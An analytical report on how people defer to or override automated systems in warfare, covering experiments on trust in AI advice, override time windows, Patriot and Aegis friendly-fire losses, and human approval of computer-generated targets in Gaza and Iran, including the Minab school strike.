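Asking officers how much they trust AI is easier than observing their decisions, but less informative. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The officers trusted AI more for strategic decisions when it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise, left people some control and was subject to international oversight. Lushenko sees this as evidence against the claim that military personnel defer to machines uncritically.

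However, the officers did not have to accept or reject any targets, and stated trust can be a poor guide to behaviour. The West Point cadets scored slightly higher than the civilians on a general measure of trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), but they followed the AI's wrong advice less than half as often.

### Why deference looks severe in some experiments and small in others

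The results differ partly because researchers count differently. Holbrook and colleagues report how often people gave way when the AI disagreed with them. The 3.9% for West Point cadets and 9.0% for civilians are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The table uses the rough estimates above to make the results more comparable.

| Participants | What they could check | Answered before seeing the advice? | Response to the machine |
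|---|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | Visible features of an aircraft, with a guide | Yes | Gave way to about 10% of wrong advice that contradicted them |
| Civilians in the same task | The same features | Yes | Gave way to between 18% and 35% |
| Students in the drone task | Only their memory of a symbol | Yes | Gave way in 58% of all disagreements |
| Online adults in the drone task | Only their memory of a symbol | Yes | Gave way in 67% of all disagreements |
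| Australian cadets | The object in the video | No | No significant effect of labels |

The remaining differences are large, probably mainly because the studies differed in what evidence participants could check. A cadet at West Point could compare a wing tip with the guide, and an Australian cadet could look at the object in a person's hand, but participants in the drone task could not learn anything more about the missing symbol by studying the photograph longer.

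Difficulty alone seems to matter less. In the nine-country experiment, people changed their answers after AI advice only about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds than in the easier ones. Time pressure and hidden features made those rounds harder, but participants could still see part of the aircraft. The effect may be much greater when they have nothing to check the advice against, although no experiment here isolated that factor.

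A weapon crew could therefore defer to the machine on some targets and not on others, even on the same screen. An operator with a sharp live image of an ambulance may well reject the label "military truck". The same operator has much less evidence to check the label "command post" against when it is applied to an ordinary-looking building, because the building's use may be recorded only in a file. In that case the operator is closer to the position of the people in the drone task.

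The participants also differed in military training. Both groups of cadets had it, but neither drone experiment recruited military personnel. The West Point cadets were much better at their task in practice than the civilians. Soldiers may not have resisted the random robot any better, though, since training in aircraft recognition or the rules of engagement does not help people remember whether they saw a tick or a tilde.

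Whether people made their own judgement before seeing the machine's advice does not explain how much they deferred to it. They answered first in both the aircraft and drone tasks, yet deference was modest in one and severe in the other. The Australian cadets saw the labels together with the scene and mostly relied on their own judgement. Committing to an answer first may still help, but it evidently doesn't stop people from deferring when they have little confidence in that answer.

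In all three tasks, the machines were right only about half the time and participants used them for no more than 12 decisions, whereas a military operator might work for months with a system that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. The low rates among cadets may therefore underestimate how often experienced operators would accept a rare mistake from a system they trust.

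A machine that is right half the time also makes algorithm aversion hard to study, because people who are at least as accurate as the machine would lose nothing on average by ignoring all its advice. Ignoring all the advice of a machine that is right 95% of the time would be a serious mistake for anyone less accurate. A fairer test would use a system with realistic accuracy, let people learn how accurate it is, and record separately how often they accept its errors and how often they reject correct advice that contradicts their own judgement.

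### A correct identification can still lead to an unlawful attack

None of these experiments tested whether people can recognise a violation of international humanitarian law. In the aircraft task, the right answer depended on whose aircraft it was. In the drone task, it depended on a symbol the experimenters had placed on a photograph.

The Australian experiment came closer, because the researchers told cadets that some civilians in the area carried weapons and that they could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. But the researchers scored shooting as correct whenever the person produced a weapon, and participants remarked that the enemy was always obvious and behaved with plain hostility. No scene showed an armed person surrendering, and Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend using ethically ambiguous scenes in future work.

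The Israeli experiments varied the expected collateral damage, which is one factor in judging proportionality. But a lower approval rate does not show that participants recognised which strikes would be unlawful. They could have been reluctant to kill civilians even when the law allowed it, or to take the blame. To test legal judgement, researchers would need to compare each decision with an independent assessment of the expected harm and the military advantage.

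An operator could score highly at identifying targets and still misjudge whether an attack is lawful. Suppose software correctly labels a man as an enemy fighter while he is raising his hands to surrender. An operator who accepts the label and approves the attack would get full marks in a test of identification, even though the attack would be unlawful.

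## Time to intervene, and the record of the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems

The West Point cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft, and they completed the task with a click. Stopping a real weapon takes longer. The operator must notice the cue and act on it, and the weapon must respond, all within the override window, which runs from the first visible cue to the last moment when a command can still stop the attack.

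### Fitting an override into the window

Suppose an air-defence crew has a window of 60 seconds and normally needs 50. The figures are illustrative.

| Task | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Notice the cue | 10 |
| Understand what it means | 10 |
| Cross-check it with another source | 15 |
| Decide | 8 |
| Send the command | 4 |
| Wait for the weapon to stop | 3 |
| Total | 50 |

The crew has 10 seconds to spare. If a second radar track occupies the crew for 10 seconds, no margin remains, and if it occupies them for 15 seconds, the command takes effect five seconds too late. Dealing with both tracks properly, one after the other, would take 100 seconds.

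A hurried crew can save the most time by skipping the cross-check, which is also the task most likely to expose the machine's mistake. Time pressure can therefore cause an error of judgement as well as a late command. An investigator might find that the crew acted with time to spare and simply believed the label on the screen.

The time the crew needs will also vary from one occasion to the next. If it follows a bell curve with an average of 50 seconds and a standard deviation of 10, the crew will finish within 60 seconds about 84% of the time. If the second track raises the average to 60 seconds, the crew will be too late half the time.

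The window often closes before the weapon strikes. Suppose a drone is flying at 25 metres a second and its operator first sees a problem when it is 500 metres from the target. It will hit the target in 20 seconds. But if the radio link fails at 300 metres, the operator has only 8 seconds, because no command can reach the drone during the last 12. In general,

override window = (distance at which the cue appears − distance at which control ends) ÷ speed

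Delays in the link shorten this time further. If the video reaches the operator one second late and the command takes another second to arrive, 6 seconds remain. If a child comes out of a doorway when the drone is 250 metres away, the operator has no time to intervene. At this speed, the Ukrainian guidance modules that can steer a drone over its last 2,000 metres could leave a pilot without control for 80 seconds.

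An operator in the loop has no such deadline for preventing an attack, but in air defence the operator must approve a justified one in time to stop the incoming threat. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of six to seven minutes for Iraq's Al Hussein missile and three to four minutes for its Al Samoud. The crew gets only part of that time, because the radar must first detect the missile and the interceptor must have time to reach it.

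### One operator and several weapons

An operator who supervises several weapons has less time for each. Suppose the operator looks at each weapon in turn for 5 seconds, a wrongful attack must be stopped within 20 seconds of a cue appearing, and stopping it takes 10 seconds once the operator notices the cue. The operator then has to look at the right weapon within 10 seconds of the cue appearing.

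| Weapons supervised | Time for one full round | Chance of looking in time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 seconds | 100% |
| 4 | 20 seconds | 75% |
| 6 | 30 seconds | 50% |
| 12 | 60 seconds | 25% |

These figures are best cases because they assume that the operator recognises every cue at a glance and that errors occur one at a time. But weapons with the same software may all make the same mistake when they meet the same decoy. With a 20-second window and 10 seconds for each override, one person can stop at most two simultaneous attacks. A single button that halts every weapon would remove that limit, but it would also stop legitimate attacks.

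An alarm could direct the operator to the right weapon sooner, but only if the software detects that something is wrong. Extra weapons also give the operator more competing tasks, and in Parasuraman's flight-simulator experiment competing tasks made people worse at monitoring.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, and an American fighter attacked a Patriot radar. The batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that they had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

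At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The system sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. It fired, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, found that the crew had complied with its rules of engagement.

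Everything on the crew's screen supported firing. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, not just the known Iraqi threat, and were so broad that a Tornado beginning its descent met them.

The inquiry concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Other units might also have helped, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had had that picture.

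The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although the codes would not have helped if the Tornado's whole IFF unit had lost power.

Coco (2023) notes in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* that people often cite this case as an example of automation bias. The crew trusted a wrong classification but had little other evidence to weigh against it. Its best available check was to wait, which would have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

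How sure a crew should be before firing depends on how many people the missile could kill. The MIT slides estimate that failing to fire at a missile could lead to thousands of deaths, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than 10 people. If we take 1,000 and 10 as rough figures and count only lives, firing is the better choice whenever the chance that the track is a missile exceeds about 1% (10 ÷ 1,010). That threshold may suit a ballistic missile with a chemical warhead, but an anti-radiation missile mainly threatens the battery. If it would kill four soldiers and the aircraft carries two people, the threshold is 33% (2 ÷ 6). A crew that has learned to fire early at every threat will therefore fire too readily at a suspected anti-radiation missile.

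The next day, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. An expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* thought the pilot probably knew a ground radar was tracking him but may have taken it for an Iraqi one. So the pilot, too, had to judge a threat quickly and from incomplete information.

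The military news site StrategyPage reported in *Air Defense* (2003) that the Patriot crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, nobody was at the controls to break the radar's lock.

Pilots sometimes tried to get a Patriot overridden from outside the battery. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes an account of aircrews making "frantic calls" to radar control planes to have a Patriot release its lock. These aircrews knew for certain that the track was friendly, but their message had to pass through the control plane to the right battery, and each step used up some of the time left to intervene.

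### How a safeguard failed

After the Tornado loss, commanders told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status, which was meant to give commanders a second look at each target. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this arrangement failed. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot and other air-defence systems for more than 35 years.

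About a week after the F-16 incident, the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile and instead found a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot was killed.

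The false track came from interference between Patriot radars. When radars close to one another followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles (Ding, 2024, *Machine Failing*).

Commanders had put a person back in the loop, but they had given one order two meanings, so the director approved an attack without realising it. A separate control used only to approve firing would have prevented this, whatever mode the batteries were in.

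The crew still had a chance to intervene after launch, because a Patriot crew can abort an interceptor in flight. An Army board of inquiry decided that there had been enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand for the director. According to a Washington Post report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the military took more than 20 months to release its investigation's findings, which attributed the loss to operators at two Patriot batteries. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he attributes the board's reasoning to hindsight bias. He also doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that it had engaged an F/A-18.

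The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask, so in Hawley's view the order effectively removed Patriot from the war. Luckily, Iraq had no more missiles for it to stop. The danger of not firing had been clear since 1991, when a software timing error kept a Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks in Saudi Arabia.

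### Training, doctrine or design

The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot's missile defence in 2003 was a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles did any damage. But two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft.

The board blamed three shortfalls for the friendly-fire incidents. Encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems did not share information well, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The operating protocol was largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software.

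That protocol suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 batteries in place, the radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a one-in-a-million chance of misidentification could produce several errors. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

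Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system from the 1970s designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to confuse with a warhead. Patriot works lower down, among airliners, friendly fighters and drones, where tracks are more ambiguous. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode. The guidance changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which the Army used Patriot against Scuds and became overconfident in the system.

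The Army then reduced the experience and training of Patriot crews. Its own inquiry into the 2003 losses criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. In a message to Hawley's laboratory, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

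Hawley had warned of these dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. Hawley is partly defending his own advice, but he wrote the warning 11 years before the accidents, which makes it much better evidence than an explanation devised afterwards.

Ding puts more weight on how the Army bought and designed Patriot. Engineers set the requirements early and asked for users' opinions late, when major changes were too expensive. He doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, because faults in Patriot's identification friend or foe (IFF) system left them little time or information to override a classification.

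The British inquiry suggests that training could still have helped. If crews had practised spotting false alarms, they might have known to wait for the track to change. Ding cites Scharre's finding that tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that the Army neither corrected the fault nor included it in operator training. A crew that knew about the fault would have had a reason to doubt the symbol on its screen. Better software would have been a stronger safeguard, though, because it would not have relied on someone remembering the fault in the one minute that mattered.

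According to Hawley, the Army later accepted that Patriot can be wrong, added oversight to engagement decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But training did not become much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they were fully proficient. Similar errors kept appearing in tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

Hawley would keep the automatic mode, because people who insist on checking each missile may be overwhelmed if dozens of ballistic missiles arrive together. He thinks crews should learn through experience when to trust the system and when to look more closely.

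### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airfield with both civilian and military traffic. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter, and the captain, Will Rogers, ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board the airliner.

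The ship's Aegis system had collected correct data. The aircraft was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew concluded that it was descending at the speed of a fighter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. Officials confirmed in the Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending* that two nearby American frigates also had radar data showing that it was level or climbing.

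The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* traces the misidentification to an operator who detected a military IFF signal, known as Mode II, from another plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas and attributed it to the airliner. Aegis also detected the airliner's own civilian signal, but this did not settle the plane's identity for the officer coordinating air defence, because Iranian military aircraft were known to transmit both kinds of signal.

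The officer then had a sailor check the published flight schedule. The sailor found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai, its destination, were in different time zones. The Aegis crew had made the kind of cross-check that the Patriot crew lacked the time or means to make, but the result reinforced the Aegis crew's mistake.

The crew's belief that the airliner was descending is harder to explain. The Aegis display showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads, on paper or with a calculator while the ship was in combat. Ding reports that during development an engineer who had served on warships argued fiercely with his boss for an indicator of the rate of change in altitude, without success. Some operators may also have confused the aircraft's altitude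 with its range, which was falling as it approached.

Another possible explanation is that the Vincennes crew used an outdated track number, the number Aegis uses to label an aircraft. One reconstruction suggests that the system automatically replaced the airliner's track number, 4474, with one entered by the frigate USS Sides, then assigned 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier far away. When the crew asked for the altitude of track 4474, they would have received the altitude of the Navy aircraft, which was descending.

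Iran Air 655 would have been saved if the crew had trusted the Aegis system's data on the airliner. But if the track-number explanation is right, the crew may have thought they were trusting that data. The display made it hard to see which aircraft the data described or how its altitude was changing, so good data were not enough to prevent the mistake.

The crew had about four minutes between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire, roughly four times as long as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. They spent part of that time fighting the gun battle and collecting reports that were wrong. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said Rogers "never received the clear evidence" he thought he needed to show the aircraft was not a threat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

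The frigate Sides identified the aircraft as non-hostile only seconds before the launch, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*. Even if the Sides had immediately messaged the Vincennes, the Vincennes crew would have had very little time to understand the message and stop the launch.

The official findings contradict some commentary on this case, including Kania's claim in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* (2018) that Aegis identified the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted the system too much to question it. The crew misunderstood what the system was displaying. Nothing suggests that they knowingly rejected a correct output, so calling the accident algorithm aversion would also be misleading.

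### How the Army and Navy used automation

Kahn and colleagues compared the two services for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and found that the Army favoured the machine's decisions, while the Navy favoured those of its sailors.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. The Navy can also switch on separate automatic functions for sending identification friend or foe (IFF) queries, identifying tracks, removing false tracks and firing.

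Having a person approve each shot did not always protect friendly aircraft from Patriot. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator approved firing on a misidentified track. The Army's training and confidence in the system could therefore matter as much as whether it was in automatic or semi-automatic mode.

| | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Iran Air 655, 1988 |
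|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine indicated | An anti-radiation missile | A ballistic missile that did not exist | A climbing aircraft with a civilian signal |
| What the crew believed | The machine's label | The machine's label | A descending fighter |
| Evidence against firing | A change in flight path if the crew waited, and information held by other units | Evidence available after launch, according to the Army board | The ship's own data and the frigates' radars |
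| Would trusting the machine have prevented the loss? | No | No | Yes |

The difference between the services is less clear under time pressure. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that IFF equipment might malfunction and advised crews to have as many aircraft as possible inspect an unidentified contact. But it also required them to assume the contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct reply. A Navy crew following that rule might well have fired at the Tornado too.

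The manual also dates from three years after the Vincennes accident, so it is weak evidence of how the Navy trained that crew. The Army guidance comes from a different decade and war. The Vincennes faced a threat from gunboats, whereas the Patriot batteries guarded against missiles amid thousands of friendly flights. These differences could explain much of what happened, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of each service's attitude to automation. Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach is fail-safe.

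### What a handful of accidents can show

Neither "trust the machine" nor "trust the crew" is an adequate instruction, since the first would not have saved the Tornado and the second would not have saved Iran Air 655. These cases cannot show which service's approach is safer, because accident reports mostly leave out the errors that crews caught.

An analyst comparing two services' crews would need to know how many wrongful machine decisions each faced, how many they stopped and how many proper engagements they blocked by mistake. Accident counts alone are not enough. If one service's crews stopped 99 of 100 wrongful decisions and another's stopped one of two, each service would have one accident to investigate.

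Adding more accidents does not solve this problem. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, also covers the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Iran in 2020. These cases widen the range of forces and equipment, but nobody stopped the attack in either. Successful overrides are probably less likely to become public unless the stakes were extraordinary. Coco recounts a famous one from 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a warning of American nuclear missiles to be false.

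Not all recent losses fit the contrast between Army and Navy practice. In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported that most observers suspected a Patriot battery, but anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. Neither government had explained the cause, so it would be premature to count this as another Patriot error. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reported that one American aircraft shot down another, an F-16, on 4 December 2026. The investigation had just begun.

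The Navy's 2024 accident is better documented. On 22 December, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea against Houthi missiles and drones from Yemen. Its crew mistook two returning F/A-18s for anti-ship missiles and fired at both, according to Business Insider. One missile shot down one jet, whose crew ejected safely, and the other narrowly missed.

The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", to warn of possible friendly fire, but commanders saw the danger too late to use it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Navy investigators blamed rushed training, failed equipment and a rapid series of missteps. The Navy gives its sailors a large part in identifying targets, yet it had again fired on an aircraft it should have protected.

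The Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft that night but did not fire. Knowing why could be as useful as knowing why it fired at the other two.

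## Human approval of computer-generated targets in Gaza and Iran

People planning an air strike on a building usually have much more time than an air-defence crew, and several of them have to agree before launch. In Gaza from 2023 and in Iran in 2026, armed forces used decision-support systems to prepare many such strikes. Both forces maintain that people made the decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, stressed that humans always make the final call on targets, according to The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war*.

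### How a target reaches approval

American forces usually choose a fixed target, such as a naval base, well in advance. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), analysts normally study satellite images and other intelligence and add the site to a list, sometimes decades before a war. CENTCOM maintains the list for its region, and military lawyers examine it. Reviewers look at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice anything odd, they normally ask for a further check with software that looks for changes between satellite images.

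Each of these people can stop the attack. An analyst can correct the entry, a lawyer can object, a reviewer can ask for newer images, and the commander can refuse or wait. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes another check, target vetting, which tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Vetting is optional. People late in the process depend heavily on those before them.

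The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines much of this work in one program. Albergotti reports that users can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, and can compare the fuel and munitions needed for different ways of hitting a target. Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, scans and summarises documents for the system.

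A list of people needs more checking than a list of buildings because people move. The approver has to know who each person is, where they are now and who is with them.

### Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli system that helped to produce lists of suspected militants. Yuval Abraham described it in *'Lavender'*, an April 2024 article for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, the software learned the characteristics of known militants, such as their phone contacts and chat groups. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. In the first weeks of the war, it marked up to 37,000 people as suspects.

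The officers said that about two weeks into the war, the army manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. It found that Lavender was correct in about 90% of cases, and then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on a target. This review was mainly meant to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their fighting ranks.

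If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. Checking a target's sex could catch an error only if Lavender had picked a woman. It would miss men who were wrongly marked because they shared a militant's nickname or used a militant's old phone, both of which the officers gave as causes of error. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

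The true error rate may also have been higher than 10%. One source told Abraham that the engineers had trained Lavender partly on data about employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the people checking the sample used an equally broad definition of a militant, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that an attack would comply with the law and with military directives.

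Both sides therefore say that software supplies information about suspects and a person makes the decision, but they disagree about how independent the person's check was. Outsiders cannot determine which side is right, because Abraham's sources are anonymous and the military has not published its review records. The six officers' accounts are detailed and largely agree, but they cannot show how every unit worked.

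The location of a correctly identified target could also be out of date. Abraham's sources described another program, "Where's Daddy?", that alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home. Hours could pass between the alert and the bombing. In some cases, the officers said, the air force destroyed a house and killed a family after the target had left, because nobody had checked again that he was there.

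### The rules that commanders set

The standards that commanders chose may have been a bigger problem than hurried approval, and the Washington Post's *Israel built an 'AI factory' for war. It unleashed it in Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024) gives them more attention. Before the war, the military required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a prediction by Lavender. It lowered this to one at the start of the war, and a soldier told the Post that some poorly trained troops attacked people without any confirmation.

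The number of civilian deaths that commanders would accept also rose. A former legal adviser to the military told the Post that in 2014 the limit had been one civilian for a senior militant. Breaking the Silence, a group of Israeli veterans that collects soldiers' testimony, put the limit in the Gaza war at about 15 civilians for a junior militant. Abraham's sources put it at 15 or 20.

These limits can matter more than the time spent on each name. Suppose a force plans to bomb 100 homes, each containing one targeted man and five civilians, and the software has misidentified 10 of the targets. A perfect reviewer would cancel those 10 strikes and save 60 people, the 10 misidentified men and the 50 civilians with them. The other 90 strikes would still kill 450 civilians, because the commander had accepted those deaths in advance, and only a lower limit could prevent them.

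The cut-off score has a similar effect. Suppose a high cut-off produces 10,000 names, of which 5% are wrong, and a lower one produces 30,000, of which 10% are wrong. Lowering the cut-off gives reviewers three times as many names to check and raises the number of errors they have to find from 500 to 3,000. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds may be careless, but someone more senior chose the length of the list and the check that officers had to make.

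### How much time each target gets

There is no public figure for Iran comparable to the 20 seconds in Gaza, but the pace of the campaign allows a rough estimate of review time. The Decoder reports that Maven, with Claude built into it, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. If, purely for illustration, 20 reviewers were on duty around the clock, they would have 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 minutes between them, or about 29 minutes per target. If two people had to review every target separately, each would have about 14 minutes. At the rate the Pentagon's AI chief gave under oath, 2,000 targets in 96 hours, the same 20 reviewers would have about 58 minutes per target, with one person reviewing each.

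These averages exclude work done before the war, when analysts listed many of the Iranian targets. If the analysts had properly cleared 700 of the 1,000 targets by then, reviewers could have spent 96 minutes on each of the remaining 300. New or moving targets, such as missile launchers, would still have needed quick decisions.

Clearing targets early helps only if someone keeps the clearances up to date. If a command had 5,000 fixed sites on its list and a proper recheck took two hours, rechecking every site once a year would take 10,000 hours, the full-time work of about five analysts. That is a small team for a large military, and it would do most of its work in peacetime, without the pressure of a pending strike.

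### The Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. A later Bloomberg investigation found that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children.

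The evidence that the United States was responsible is strong. ProPublica reports that the research group Bellingcat authenticated video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school, and no other party to the war is known to have Tomahawks. In March a US official and another person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the initial inquiry pointed to the US military and probably to an intelligence error. But in July Associated Press (2026) reported that the Trump administration had yet to accept blame directly.

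There were several chances to discover the mistake.

| Cue or check | Who could have used it | Why it did not stop the strike | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible changes to the site | Anyone comparing images from different years | The coordinates came from old data | Strong, because satellite images show the changes |
| An analyst's note from 2019 | Users of one intelligence tool | The tool had no link to the target database | Press reports about the inquiry |
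| Stale-data warnings | Database users and senior commanders | Commanders bypassed the warnings to save time | Three anonymous sources |
| Target vetting | Commanders and intelligence analysts | Unknown | Nobody has confirmed whether it took place |
| Final review before the strike | Reviewers with access to new images | Unknown | Former officials describe the usual practice, not this case |
| Advice from civilian-protection staff | Strike planners | The Pentagon had cut these teams by 90% | The cut is public, but its effect here is uncertain |

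In 2013 the school building was part of the military compound. By 2016 a fence separated the two, according to Just Security, and the watchtowers were gone. The school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), Chinese state news agency Xinhua's summary of a CNN report, adds that an image from December 2025 appeared to show many people playing in the yard.

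An analyst noticed the change in 2019. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst recorded it in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) mentions a surveillance tool that detected the changes but whose findings never reached the database. This may be the same tool, so the two accounts may describe the same warning.

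The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. According to CNN's report of 7 July, both systems carried warnings that staff had to update information about Iranian targets before using it. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency".

According to Xinhua's summary, that decision was made under pressure from Pentagon leaders, who had been pushing officers for targets. Analysts first updated the targets that seemed most dangerous, such as missile launchers and aircraft, so many lower-priority targets still had old data when the attack began. That order was reasonable, since launchers move and can fire, but an attack on a low-priority naval base could have waited.

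The warnings did not identify the school. If hundreds of targets carried the same notice, a commander could not tell from it which one had become civilian, and officers may have grown used to seeing it. Still, rechecking the targets need not have taken long. If 400 of 1,000 targets had warnings and each recheck took 29 minutes, 20 reviewers would have finished in just under 10 hours. The commanders could have left those 400 targets until the second day, although they may have wanted to hit everything on the first while they had the advantage of surprise.

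If CNN's sources are right, the Minab warnings reached people with the authority to stop the strike. They knew that the data needed checking, so the failure came when they decided to go ahead. At Kunduz, by contrast, headquarters held a no-strike list but nobody realised that the hospital was on it.

Others in the process probably lacked this cue. Albergotti points out that a reviewer with old information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared recent images with earlier ones. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. If the target was vetted, reviewers missed a fence and three entrances, which would be at least as worrying as skipping the vetting.

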